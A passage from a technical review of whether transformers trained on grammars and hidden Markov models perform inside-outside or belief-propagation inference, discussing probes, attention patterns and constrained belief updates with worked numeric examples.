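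That sum is too large to compute tree by tree. A sentence of 25 words has about 1.3 trillion binary trees. But it has only 325 spans, or stretches of adjacent words, and different trees share many of their spans. The inside-outside algorithm, which J. K. Baker published in 1979, therefore stores its results by span. The inside probability α(A,i,j) is the probability that nonterminal A produces words i to j. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, compute it by trying every rule and every place k to split the span:

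$$\alpha(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}P(A\to BC)\,\alpha(B,i,k)\,\alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

The outside probability β(A,i,j) is the probability that the grammar produces all the other words and leaves an A to fill the gap. In a sentence of L words, it is

$$\beta(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}P(B\to CA)\,\alpha(C,k,i-1)\,\beta(B,k,j)+\sum_{k=j+1}^{L}P(B\to AC)\,\alpha(C,j+1,k)\,\beta(B,i,k)\Big]$$

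Multiplying α by β and dividing by the probability of the sentence gives the probability that words i to j form a phrase of type A.

If we know the tree, each span has only one possible split, so the inside probabilities are BP's upward messages and the outside probabilities are its downward messages. The exclusion rule also holds, because the outside probability β of a span uses the inside probability of its neighbour but not the span's own. When the tree is unknown, the algorithm also sums over the possible split points k.

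### Two parses of three words

Suppose the root becomes an adjective followed by a pair with probability 0.6, or a pair followed by a noun with probability 0.4. A pair is adjective–noun or noun–noun, with probability 0.5 each. The choice of particular words doesn't depend on the tree, so we can leave it out.

In "small car factory", the pairs "small car" and "car factory" each have an inside probability of 0.5. Their outside probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so the products are 0.2 and 0.3. The sentence has probability 0.5, so the probability that "car factory" is a phrase is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

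Now suppose the middle word is masked. If it is an adjective, as in "small old factory", only the tree that pairs the last two words is possible, with weight 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If it is a noun, both trees are possible, and their total weight is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The probability of an adjective is therefore 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. BP would put this probability at 0.5 on the tree that pairs the last two words and at 0 on the other. Inside-outside averages these two answers, weighted by the trees' posterior probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25.

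### A transformer that runs inside-outside

Zhao and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out this algorithm. In their construction, the vector at each position stores the inside probabilities of all spans that start or end there. The recursion for the span from i to j uses only spans that start at i and spans that end at j, so the vectors at i and j hold all the necessary probabilities. Attention multiplies the vectors at two positions to get a score, and when the query matrix contains the rule probabilities, that score equals α(A,i,j).

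Each layer handles all spans of one length, starting with the shortest. About L layers fill the inside table for a sentence of L words, and about L more fill the outside table. The smaller of two versions needs 2L − 1 layers, with one attention head per nonterminal in each layer. Both versions replace the softmax in attention with ReLU, so they aren't quite standard transformers.

This is expensive for English. Zhao and colleagues used a grammar with 1,600 nonterminals, learned from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-annotated parse trees. For 25 words, the sizes compare as follows with BERT, a widely used encoder:

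| | Layers | Heads per layer | Entries per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact construction | 49 | 1,600 | about 80,000 |
| Approximate construction | 51 | 15 | 1,275 |
| BERT | 12 | 12 | 768 |

The approximate version keeps only the 20 most common phrase types and 45 word classes. It then compresses the 20 probabilities for each span into 15 numbers, using linear maps fitted to the correlations between phrase types. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on treebank sentences, these approximations lowered the F1 score from 78.8 to 71.3. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found, and a trivial parser that always branches to the right scores below 40. Perplexity on masked words rose from 50.8 to 55.5. So a network not much wider than BERT could parse reasonably well, but it would still need four times as many layers, a gap that Zhao and colleagues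 say they don't know how to close.

They also prove that inside-outside achieves the lowest possible loss for masked-word prediction on PCFG data. It does so because it computes the exact distribution of the missing word, as BP does on a fixed tree. Any other exact method would achieve the same loss.

### What probes find in trained encoders

To see what training produces, Zhao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-style encoders on ten million sentences from the English PCFG. Earlier probes on natural text may have relied on meaning as a clue to structure. Maudslay and Cotterell found in 2021 that such probes did much worse on grammatical nonsense. PCFG text doesn't provide that clue, because only the grammar determines which words occur together.

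One set of probes reconstructed whole trees. A network with 16 hidden units predicted how the depth of the tree changes from one word to the next, using the vectors at each word and at the end of the sentence. The resulting trees scored an F1 of 73.7 for a 12-layer encoder, compared with 81.6 for inside-outside with the true grammar and 39.1 for a probe on the encoder's input vectors.

However, a probe that read the input vectors of three adjacent words scored 62.7, so neighbouring words reveal much of the tree without long-range computation. Depth also mattered little. An encoder with one layer scored 64.8, and one with three layers scored 72.6. Zhao and colleagues warn that F1 counts every phrase equally and that most phrases are short, so a high score needn't reflect knowledge of the longer ones.

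Their other probes tested the algorithm more directly. From the last-layer vectors at the two ends of a span, these probes predicted the inside-outside probability that the span is a phrase, scaled by the largest such value in the sentence. As a control, Zhao and colleagues assigned a random number to every pair of words and trained the same probes to predict that number from the two ends. The correlations for the 12-layer encoder were:

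| Span length | Linear probe | Linear, control | Two-layer probe | Two-layer, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Zhao and colleagues find the high correlation for ten-word spans surprising, but the same probe reached 0.68 on random numbers, so it can score well by memorising pairs of words. The linear probe did better on the random numbers than on the real probabilities. The evidence is good for short spans but weak for long ones, where inside-outside improves most on a local guess.

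For ten-word spans, the rank correlation was only 0.43. Zhao and colleagues explain that most spans have probabilities close to zero, which are hard to rank, while the ordinary correlation depends mainly on the few large values. A one-layer encoder also reached an ordinary correlation of 0.68, although a single layer cannot build the probabilities of longer spans from those of shorter ones.

Inside-outside probabilities can also coincide with much simpler features. The grammar for "small car factory" allows three patterns: adjective–adjective–noun, adjective–noun–noun and noun–noun–noun. The last two words form a phrase with probability 1, 0.6 and 0, respectively. We can get these values by adding 0.6 if the first word is an adjective and 0.4 if the second is. A linear probe would therefore recover the exact probabilities from a network that had stored only the class of each word. English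 is much more complex, but word classes and neighbouring words still carry a lot of information about its phrases.

The attention patterns fit the construction only loosely. Later layers generally attend to more distant words, as expected if spans grow with depth, but each trained layer mixes many distances, whereas each layer of the construction handles one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their encoders may use a mechanism very different from inside-outside and that its vectors may just happen to contain the same information. Given how much a single layer or three adjacent words can explain, their probes do little to rule this out.

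### Dynamic programming in decoders

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained decoders to predict the next symbol on harder grammars. Their main grammars have seven levels with only three symbols at each level below the root, and most sentences are 200 to 350 symbols long. With so few symbols, a short stretch of a sentence could often belong to several different phrases, so local clues aren't enough to find the tree.

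Parsing such sentences normally takes dynamic programming, such as the inside-outside algorithm, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones and combining them. Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of both steps. For storage, linear probes on the last layer recovered the hidden symbols above each position, and the vectors around the end of a phrase were enough to identify that phrase. For combination, a parser has to move information between the ends of adjacent phrases to join them, and attention was strongest between these positions, even after they subtracted the average attention for each distance.

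One comparison weakens the link between the two findings. It uses a network trained with heads that always average over a fixed number of preceding symbols, whatever those symbols are. Such a network can't direct its attention from one phrase ending to the next, because the endings fall in different places in every sentence. Yet on the hardest grammar, probes identified the symbol just below the root with 93.5% accuracy, the same as in a network with ordinary attention based on relative positions. Accuracy was 68.6% in a network with random weights. Probes can therefore recover the hidden symbols without the attention pattern that suggests dynamic programming. Ordinary attention did improve the predictions, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of 0.00043, compared with 0.00112 for fixed attention.

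The probes also covered only the correct tree. An inside table stores a probability for each possible phrase, including phrases that look possible locally but don't fit the rest of the sentence. A network that stored only the correct symbols would pass Allen-Zhu and Li's test. They claim that decoders largely mimic some kind of dynamic programming, but they don't claim to have identified a particular algorithm, since the steps of a dynamic program can be ordered in exponentially many ways.

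The result was weaker for DeBERTa, an encoder that Allen-Zhu and Li trained to fill in masked symbols. Probes found the symbol below the root with only 77.5% accuracy. They suggest that an encoder can guess a masked symbol by matching patterns in the twenty or so symbols around it, without parsing the whole sentence. This would also explain why Zhao and colleagues' encoders improved so little with depth, from a perplexity of 110.6 with one layer to 106.7 with twelve. Inside-outside may be optimal for masked-word prediction and still offer only a small gain over local guessing.

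### When many trees are plausible

The sums over trees matter most when a sentence has many plausible parses. Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023), in *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, tested encoders on this by training them to output the tree that CKY would find. CKY is the classical algorithm for finding the single most probable tree, and it takes maxima where the inside recursion takes sums. They generated random grammars with 20 nonterminals and added training sentences until performance stopped improving, at about 200,000. The uncertainty about the tree given the sentence, measured as entropy, rose with the number of rules:

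| Rules | Entropy | F1, ordinary transformer | F1, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| 400 | 3.99 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| 800 | 9.74 | 74.8 | 81.8 |

The networks' trees were clearly worse than CKY's. With 800 rules, their log probability per rule was 0.45 lower, which makes each rule about 64% as probable on average. Near-ties, where F1 penalises a network for choosing a different tree that is almost as good, could therefore explain only some of the decline. Khalighinejad and colleagues conclude that, in their set-up, the encoders weren't running anything like CKY. Their best variant applies the same layer repeatedly, as an algorithm would, and reads the tree from the gradient of a score, because one can also compute CKY's tree as a gradient.

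These encoders learned to pick the single best tree, while predicting a masked word requires an average over trees. A network could be bad at choosing between trees with similar probabilities and still get the average nearly right. A network can also parse well without CKY. On English treebank sentences, a fine-tuned BERT that labelled every span independently scored 95.6, about as well as a parser that ran CKY on top of BERT.

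*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) measures how close networks come to exact probabilities. It extends the Random Hierarchy Model so that a symbol can have two or three children, so the parse tree varies between sentences. The fraction f of pairs and triples that the grammar allows controls the ambiguity. The networks had to identify the root symbol from the whole sentence, a task for which the inside algorithm is optimal. At f = 0.6 and 0.8, many sentences are compatible with several roots, but with enough data, the loss of convolutional networks still fell to the optimal value.

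So a deep network can match exact inference despite ambiguity, at least on trees with two levels. But Parley and colleagues tested transformers only at low ambiguity, where the data the transformers needed grew with the number of symbols at the same rate as for convolutional networks. Their results leave open whether a transformer would also succeed on the highly ambiguous grammars.

### How much depth parsing needs

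Zhao and colleagues' construction needs about 50 layers for an average sentence, while three trained layers did almost as well as twelve. The trained networks therefore can't be using this construction, but an exact method with fewer layers might exist. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) examines the simpler task of deciding whether a grammar allows a sentence. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no standard transformer can do this for every context-free grammar and every sentence length. A transformer that repeats its layers can, and the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the sentence length N. But it also needs on the order of N⁶ blank symbols as working space, or N³ if the grammar is unambiguous. For 25 words, N⁶ is about 244 million and N³ is 15,625. Exact parsing in a few layers is thus possible in principle, but this method needs far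 more working space than the trained encoders had.

Parley measured the depth that decoders need in practice. The task was to predict the last word of a sentence from a three-level grammar with eight symbols per level and 1,872 possible tree shapes. All test sentences came from the tree shape in which every symbol has three children, which accounts for about one in 8,000 training sentences.

The loss fell in stages, and Parley can calculate the loss at each stage. At first, the decoders used only the two preceding words and couldn't tell whether the last three words formed one phrase or belonged to two, which gives a loss of about 1.21 nats. Recognising the phrase before those three words resolves the ambiguity and lowers the loss to about 0.69. Applying the exact algorithm, inside-outside, to two levels of rules gives about 0.35, and applying it to all three gives about 0.26. Decoders with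 six layers matched this final average loss.

Three layers were enough to reach the optimum when all training sentences had the same tree. After each successive layer, a linear probe could predict the last word as well as an exact method that used one more level of rules. When the trees varied, three layers never reached the optimum, even in a wider network trained for about ten million steps. Since the grammar and the test sentences were the same in both cases, the need for extra depth must come from inferring the tree. Six layers would allow one upward and one downward pass through three levels.

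Decoders with twelve layers did no better than those with six. In both, the highest hidden symbol became readable around the middle layers, and the prediction of the last word kept improving over the second half of the layers. This order fits the inside-outside algorithm, but the deeper network took twice as many layers to do the same work, which doesn't fit a fixed number of layers per round.

Parley probed for hidden symbols and the last word, not for outside probabilities, and didn't alter any activations. Gradual improvement in the second half would also appear in a network that refined its guess some other way. The grammar had f = 0.25, low enough that nearly every sentence has only one possible tree once the rules are known. The decoders therefore had to find the right tree but seldom had to weigh complete trees against each other, which is necessary to get 0.375 for "small ___ factory".

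## Next-token prediction on a three-state hidden Markov model

When the parse tree varies, it is hard to say which messages a network should pass in which layer. A hidden Markov model (HMM) avoids this problem because its graph is always a chain, and strict BP moves evidence along the chain by one position per layer. Small decoders trained on a single HMM are therefore well suited to testing strict BP as an account of in-context prediction, and researchers have worked out in some detail what the attention layer of such a decoder computes.

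### The belief triangle

Most of these experiments use an HMM called Mess3, which adds one state to the earlier two-state example. It has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three symbols with the same names. At each step the hidden state moves to each of the other two states with probability x and stays the same with probability 1 − 2x. The resulting state then emits its own symbol with probability α and each of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2.

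A belief about the state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle (a two-dimensional simplex). Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three states. Every new symbol moves the point. The exact beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, because each symbol maps the whole set of points onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself near that symbol's corner.

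In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3 with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. They fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream after the last layer to the exact beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A map fitted on only 20% of the inputs was also accurate on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best linear map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map can't produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

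For Mess3, this picture follows almost directly from good prediction. If b is the belief in state A, the probability that the next symbol is A is 0.114 + 0.659b with these settings, and the same holds for B and C. The exact belief can therefore be computed from the outputs of any network that gives the right probabilities, whatever algorithm it uses. Since the last layer is only one matrix and a softmax away from those outputs, it had to encode the belief in some form, but a good linear fit wasn't guaranteed because the softmax isn't linear.

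The picture also doesn't show how the network computes the beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention that recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a running state, contain the same geometry. They acknowledge that they didn't look for a circuit that performs Bayesian updates.

The beliefs also don't seem to become exact with more training. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on the same process for ten million steps each. The error of the linear probe and the gap between the network's loss and the best possible loss both fell steadily, roughly as power laws. But in one run of 100 million steps, the probe error eventually rose and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was settling on a representation close but not identical to the exact beliefs, and had passed closer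 to them on the way. A simple model of this idea reproduces the dip and the plateau but doesn't fit the measured values.

### One correction per symbol

The forward recursion is sequential, since the belief at step 10 requires the belief at step 9, but attention reads all earlier positions at once. Simplex (2025), the research organisation behind much of this work, describes this as a deep tension between Bayesian updating and the transformer architecture. Strict BP would resolve the tension by using one layer for each step of the recursion. Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and Shai looked for a way to resolve it within a single layer.

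In a first attention layer, the value vector at position s can depend only on the symbol at s and its position, because no information has yet moved between positions. In networks trained on Mess3, the weight that a later position d gives to s depends mainly on the distance between them. The head therefore adds up one contribution per symbol, and no contribution takes account of the other symbols. Piotrowski and colleagues propose that the network computes the following sum, which they call a constrained belief update:

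$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big]$$

Here π is the belief before any symbols arrive, which is 1/3 for every state, and P(S_d | z_s) is the correct belief about the current state if z_s were the only symbol observed. Each bracket is the correction that one symbol would justify by itself. The researchers assume that a network uses this formula and check what that implies, rather than deriving from the training loss that it must.

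For Mess3 it implies a simple rule about distance. If the belief in some state is b, then one transition later it is

$$b'=(1-2x)\,b+x\,(1-b)=x+(1-3x)\,b$$

Subtracting 1/3 from both sides gives

$$b'-\tfrac13=(1-3x)\big(b-\tfrac13\big)$$

Each transition therefore multiplies the belief's deviation from the uniform distribution by 1 − 3x. This factor is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, meaning that the matrix scales certain vectors by it without changing their direction. The correction from a symbol n steps back is (1 − 3x)ⁿ times what it was when the symbol was new. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so symbols one, two and three steps back have 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 times the weight of the latest one.

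When α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, a single A raises the belief in state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. If the first two symbols are both A, the earlier one contributes 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.147. The constrained belief is then 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747, and the exact belief is 0.735.

The sum can also be written as a recursion. If c(z) is the correction for a new symbol z, then

$$r_d-\pi=c(z_d)+(1-3x)\,(r_{d-1}-\pi)$$

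This is the forward recursion with exact transitions, except that it adds the evidence from each new symbol instead of multiplying by it and rescaling as Bayes' rule requires. Each step then only shrinks the previous result and adds a term, so all the steps can be written as one weighted sum, which attention can compute in a single layer.

### What the trained networks contain

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each of many combinations of α and x. Each transformer had a 64-entry activation vector at each position, a feed-forward block with 256 hidden units, and one or two attention heads. They ran every possible sequence of up to ten symbols through the networks and recorded the activations between the attention layer and the feed-forward block. Shai and colleagues had looked only at activations after the feed-forward blocks, where this intermediate stage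 is no longer visible.

The formula makes predictions about three components of the network, the first of which is attention. The attention weight on a symbol should fall by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step into the past, and it did. This match is a weaker test of the formula than it appears, because the researchers had already noticed the decay, and it encouraged them to adopt the formula.

The account also predicts that the value vectors for a given symbol point in the same direction at every position, because distance enters only through the attention weights. The trained value vectors were nearly parallel. Their lengths should vary inversely with the attention weights, so that the product of length and weight is correct. The networks satisfied this even at the first position, where the attention weight from the second position was much larger than the other weights between neighbours,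 because the value vector there was correspondingly short.

The first position is unusual because attention weights must sum to one. Suppose every position after the first attends to itself with the same weight. The second position must put all its remaining weight on the first, while later positions divide theirs among several symbols in proportions set by the decay. The second position's weight on the first must then be 1/(3x) times any other weight between neighbours, or about 2.2 times for x = 0.15.

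Finally, the embedding of each symbol, which is the vector the network starts from, should lie along the same line as the symbol's value vectors. This was also true, but at the first two positions the embeddings pointed opposite to the predicted direction. Piotrowski and colleagues say they don't understand why.

The geometry of the activations after attention also resembled the predicted one. The researchers displayed it using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Unlike the fitted map of Shai and colleagues, this method doesn't use the true beliefs, so it can't impose the expected shape on the data. With x = 0.15, the first two components accounted for 88% of the variance when α was 0.2 and 89% when it was 0.6. Since the predicted pattern lies in a plane, at least a tenth of the variation must come from something other than the constrained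 beliefs. Simplex likewise describes the fit as good but not perfect.

This evidence is stronger than a successful probe. In a one-layer transformer, an earlier symbol can influence the current prediction only through attention, so the attention weights and value vectors are part of the computation. But the correspondence holds in detail only when the first layer has few heads, and most practical transformers have many.

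### Negative eigenvalues and the second head

The value of x can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Above 1/3, the eigenvalue 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol's correction changes sign at every step back:

| x | Eigenvalue | One step back | Two steps back | Three steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
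| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.13 |

The reason is clearest at x = 0.5, where the hidden state changes at every step. An A one step back is evidence that the state was A and so is not A now, while an A two steps back is evidence that the state has left A and may have returned.

A single attention head can't produce this pattern because its attention weights are never negative and its value vectors can't depend on the distance to the receiving position. If its value vectors pointed away from each symbol's corner, they would be right for a distance of one step but wrong for a distance of two. Two heads can produce the pattern if one attends to positions an even number of steps back, with value vectors that point towards the corners, and the other attends to odd distances with the opposite vectors.

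The experiments confirmed this. With x = 0.5, single-head networks formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted worse than two-head networks. In the two-head networks, the heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions, and their combined attention patterns alternated in sign and shrank with distance, as the formula requires. One layer with two heads was enough for good predictions at every setting tested.

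This result is useful because strict BP doesn't predict it. Under strict BP, a layer moves evidence by exactly one step, so every message in the layer must have the same sign. One head with reversed value vectors would be enough, however negative the eigenvalue. A second head is necessary only if a single layer moves evidence over several distances at once.

For HMMs with more complicated transitions, the transition matrix can have several different eigenvalues, and the formula then splits each correction into parts that decay at different rates. Simplex interprets multi-head attention this way, with specialised heads handling separate parts of the belief update.

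### From the sum to the belief

A sum of separate corrections is not always a valid probability. In the earlier two-state HMM, which has an eigenvalue of 0.8, two 1s in a row give a sum of 1.04, while the exact belief is 0.919. No linear map can turn the sums into the exact beliefs for all longer sequences, so a non-linear block has to follow the attention layer.

Squeezing the sum into the range from 0 to 1 isn't enough either, because the sum can put sequences in the wrong order:

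| Symbols, oldest first | Sum of corrections | Exact belief in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.214 | 0.389 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.306 | 0.232 |

The sum counts each of the three 2s in the first sequence in full, although the second and third 2s mostly repeat what the first 2 had already made likely. The feed-forward block must raise 0.214 and lower 0.306. It can do this for short sequences because different sequences still have different sums. As sequences grow longer, the sums get closer together and the function that maps them to the corrected values becomes more jagged, so a network of fixed size can only approximate it. This fits Farrugia-Roberts's suggestion that training leads to a representation close but not equal to the exact beliefs.

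In the trained one-layer networks, the feed-forward block stretches some regions of the intermediate pattern and compresses others, bringing it close to the exact belief fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues have worked out how the network gathers evidence, but how the block turns that evidence into a proper belief is still largely unexplained.

The activations after attention matched the constrained update closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and drifted away from it outside this range, though the overall structure stayed similar. This is probably because the formula is a good approximation only when individual symbols reveal little. At α = 1/3, all three symbols are equally likely in every state and carry no information. Close to this value, adding the evidence from several symbols gives almost the same result as multiplying it, just as 1.01 × 1.02 is almost 1.03. With x = 0.15 and two As, the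 sum is 0.747 for α = 0.6, close to the exact value of 0.735, but 1.134 for α = 0.85, where the exact value is 0.948. The original fractal came from a process with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, for which two As give a sum of 1.289. That is a poor starting point for the feed-forward block, and the model may well learn a better one during training.

### A process where single symbols reveal nothing

The Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR) is much harder to handle with a sum of separate corrections. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they were equal and 1 if they differed, and repeats with new random bits. An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know which bits are random. The process has five hidden states, and exact inference can produce 36 different beliefs about them.

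After the bits 1, 1, the next bit has a one in three chance of completing a triple, in which case it must be 0. Otherwise it is random. The probability of a 0 is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. After 0, 1, the probability of a 0 is only 1/3. Knowing just one of the two bits doesn't help predict the next, because the prediction depends on how they combine.

The constrained update considers each symbol alone, so it misses all of this. A single 0 is slight evidence about the state when it arrives, because it may be the first bit of a triple. One step later that evidence is gone, because the second bit is random and makes the third equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every correction from an earlier symbol is therefore exactly zero, and the formula would always predict 0 and 1 with equal probability.

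A small team at a 2025 hackathon tested what trained networks do instead. Their transformer had four layers with four heads each, and its ratio of ideal to actual loss was 89%, but even constant guessing would score at least 67%. The team also recovered the 36 beliefs from the network's activations, and a network that was only guessing wouldn't contain them. As in Mess3, attention faded with distance, though in the last layer instead of the first, and the value vectors clustered loosely by symbol. The team had no formula for the rate at which attention faded, and they regard the results as preliminary.

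So the constrained update isn't a general account of how transformers infer hidden states. Its failure doesn't restore the case for strict BP, however, because a layer can gather symbols in parallel without using that particular formula to combine them. For example, attention could copy the last two bits into separate entries of the residual stream, and a feed-forward block could then compare them.

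### Beliefs spread over several layers

Many of RRXOR's 36 beliefs imply the same probabilities for the next bit but different ones for later bits. A network could discard these differences just before its output, as long as it kept them somewhere for use at later positions. Good next-token predictions therefore don't guarantee that the beliefs can be found inside a network trained on RRXOR, though they nearly do for Mess3.

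Shai and colleagues recovered the beliefs with a linear map from the activations of all the layers, joined into one long vector. They couldn't recover them from the last layer or any other single layer, so the beliefs were not where strict BP would put them. Distances between the recovered points agreed well with distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much less with distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

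Under strict BP, a network with enough layers should contain the complete belief at some layer, and shallower layers should contain recognisable beliefs based on shorter stretches of the sequence. A belief that appears only when a probe combines pieces from all the layers doesn't fit this prediction. It is also weaker evidence that the network holds the belief at all, because the probe combines the pieces and nobody has shown that the network does so itself.

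A layer could represent a belief in a form that no linear map can read. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. If no linear map can read the beliefs from a network, that therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks them.

### Several hidden processes at once

Later work from the same group uses data with more than one hidden variable at each step. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side. Three were copies of Mess3, and the other two were related processes that also have three-dimensional belief vectors. They merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols, and nothing in the symbols showed that they had parts.

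A network could represent a single belief about all the combinations of hidden states, which would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs with two dimensions each, ten in total. The activations of a four-layer transformer settled into about ten dimensions. That network had only 120 entries per position, too few for the single combined belief, but larger networks with 480 entries gave similar results. The larger networks evidently used separate beliefs even though they had room for a single combined one.

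Five separate beliefs lose some information when the processes influence one another in ways that the symbols don't reveal. Networks still adopted these separate beliefs early in training and only gradually added the dimensions needed for better predictions. BP and mean-field inference also keep a separate belief for each variable, and mean-field inference similarly ignores the dependence between variables. But these experiments concern how networks store beliefs, and they don't show that attention exchanges messages between the five variables.

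The vectors that networks store need not even be probabilities. Simplex reports experiments on processes that an ordinary HMM could generate only with infinitely many hidden states, but that a more general kind of model, related to quantum mechanics, can generate with a few. The networks represented the compact vectors of the more general model. This suggests that training favours the smallest summary of the past that is enough for prediction, and that this summary is a belief about hidden states only when the process happens to have a small HMM. (There is also preliminary evidence of belief-like triangles in a pretrained language model, Gemma-2-9B, from Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*.)

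### One parallel step or one edge per layer

One-layer networks can't show whether a deeper network would use its layers as strict BP requires, because they have no further layers in which to run more rounds. The published version of Piotrowski and colleagues' paper includes deeper networks, and reports that the first attention layer still performs the constrained update and that the later layers refine the result.

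The two accounts make different predictions about the early layers. Suppose Mess3, with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, has emitted four As. Under strict BP, the belief in state A at the last position is based on more symbols at each layer and rises through 0.6, 0.735 and 0.788 to the exact value of 0.808. Under the parallel account, the first attention layer combines all four symbols and the sum is 0.872, which is too high, so the later blocks have to lower it.

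A predictor that used only the last two symbols would give a probability of 0.422 for another A, and the full recursion gives 0.438, so the outputs would hardly distinguish the two methods. The attention patterns are much more informative, since they show the first layer using symbols several steps back, in proportions set by the eigenvalue. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore describe the transformer's method as a parallel approximation to step-by-step updating.

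The network could still be running one round of BP on a different graph, a star that connects every symbol directly to the current hidden state. BP on this graph multiplies one message per symbol, which is the same as adding their logarithms, and attention can also do that in one layer. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the log messages from one, two and three steps back have relative strengths of 0.56, 0.31 and 0.18, compared with 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 for the constrained update, so the two would be hard to tell apart from attention patterns alone.

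Under this reply, the messages are still those of BP, but the graph is no longer claimed to be the one that generated the data. The star treats the symbols as independent given the current state, which isn't true of a chain. In the two-state HMM, the star gives the exact belief after two 1s, but after three it gives 0.962 instead of the correct 0.953. The later blocks would still have to make a correction that isn't part of BP on either graph.

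For Mess3, the residual stream holds good approximations to the beliefs of the forward recursion, as the strict hypothesis predicts. But contrary to the hypothesis, the first layer gathers evidence from many steps back at once instead of passing it along the chain. The intervention described above, which alters the belief stored at an earlier position after the first layer, could test this further in the deeper networks.

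## Prediction when every sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model

The networks trained on Mess3 saw the same HMM throughout training, so their weights could store numbers that suit only that process, such as the rate at which old evidence fades. Agarwal and colleagues removed this option by drawing a new HMM for every sequence. To predict well, a network must then learn an update rule that works with whatever tables it receives. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "Bayesian wind tunnels" for such tasks, in which the experimenter can calculate the exact posterior at every step and there are too many possible HMMs for a network to memorise.

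### The two main tasks

In the HMM task, each process has five hidden states and five symbols. Agarwal and colleagues draw every row of the transition table T and the emission table E uniformly from all distributions over five outcomes. A header of ten tokens encodes both tables, and the symbols follow. The header thus supplies the tables that BP needs, which a language model would have to estimate when it met an unfamiliar HMM. They trained a nine-layer transformer on sequences of 20 symbols. (They give its size as 2.68 million parameters, but nine standard layers of the stated width would have about 7 million. If the number of layers is the mistake, the network is shallower than nine layers and the depth problem discussed below is worse.)

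In the bijection task, the hidden variable is a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network receives the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. No output occurs twice, so the exact prediction gives equal probability to all the outputs that haven't appeared yet. At the k-th pair, 21 − k outputs remain, so the entropy is log₂(21 − k) bits. A six-layer transformer matched this entropy to within about 0.007 bits. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings and it trained on 100,000.

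The bijection task is a weaker test of belief propagation because its hidden variable never changes and evidence doesn't have to travel along a chain. A single attention layer could average the outputs seen so far, and the final readout could then lower their probabilities.

### What the network predicts

Agarwal and colleagues describe the target of the HMM task in two ways. In their theory, the network predicts the next symbol, and they compare the entropy of its prediction with that of the exact next-symbol distribution. In their account of the experiment, the network outputs a belief about the current hidden state at each position, and they compare that belief with the forward recursion. These quantities differ in the two-state HMM, where after two 1s the belief in state 1 is 0.919 but the probability of another 1 is 0.701.

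The hypothesis is that networks trained only on observable symbols learn to track hidden variables because this improves their predictions. If training supplied the hidden states or the exact beliefs as targets, a network that outputs beliefs is only doing what it was trained to do. The experiment would still show that a transformer can learn to apply the forward recursion's input–output rule to new tables, but not that next-symbol prediction leads a network to compute beliefs.

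### Accuracy at the training length

The main measure is the average absolute difference between the entropy of the network's output and the exact entropy. On sequences of 20 symbols, it was 0.000075 bits, which is very small compared with the 2.32 bits of entropy in a uniform distribution over five outcomes.

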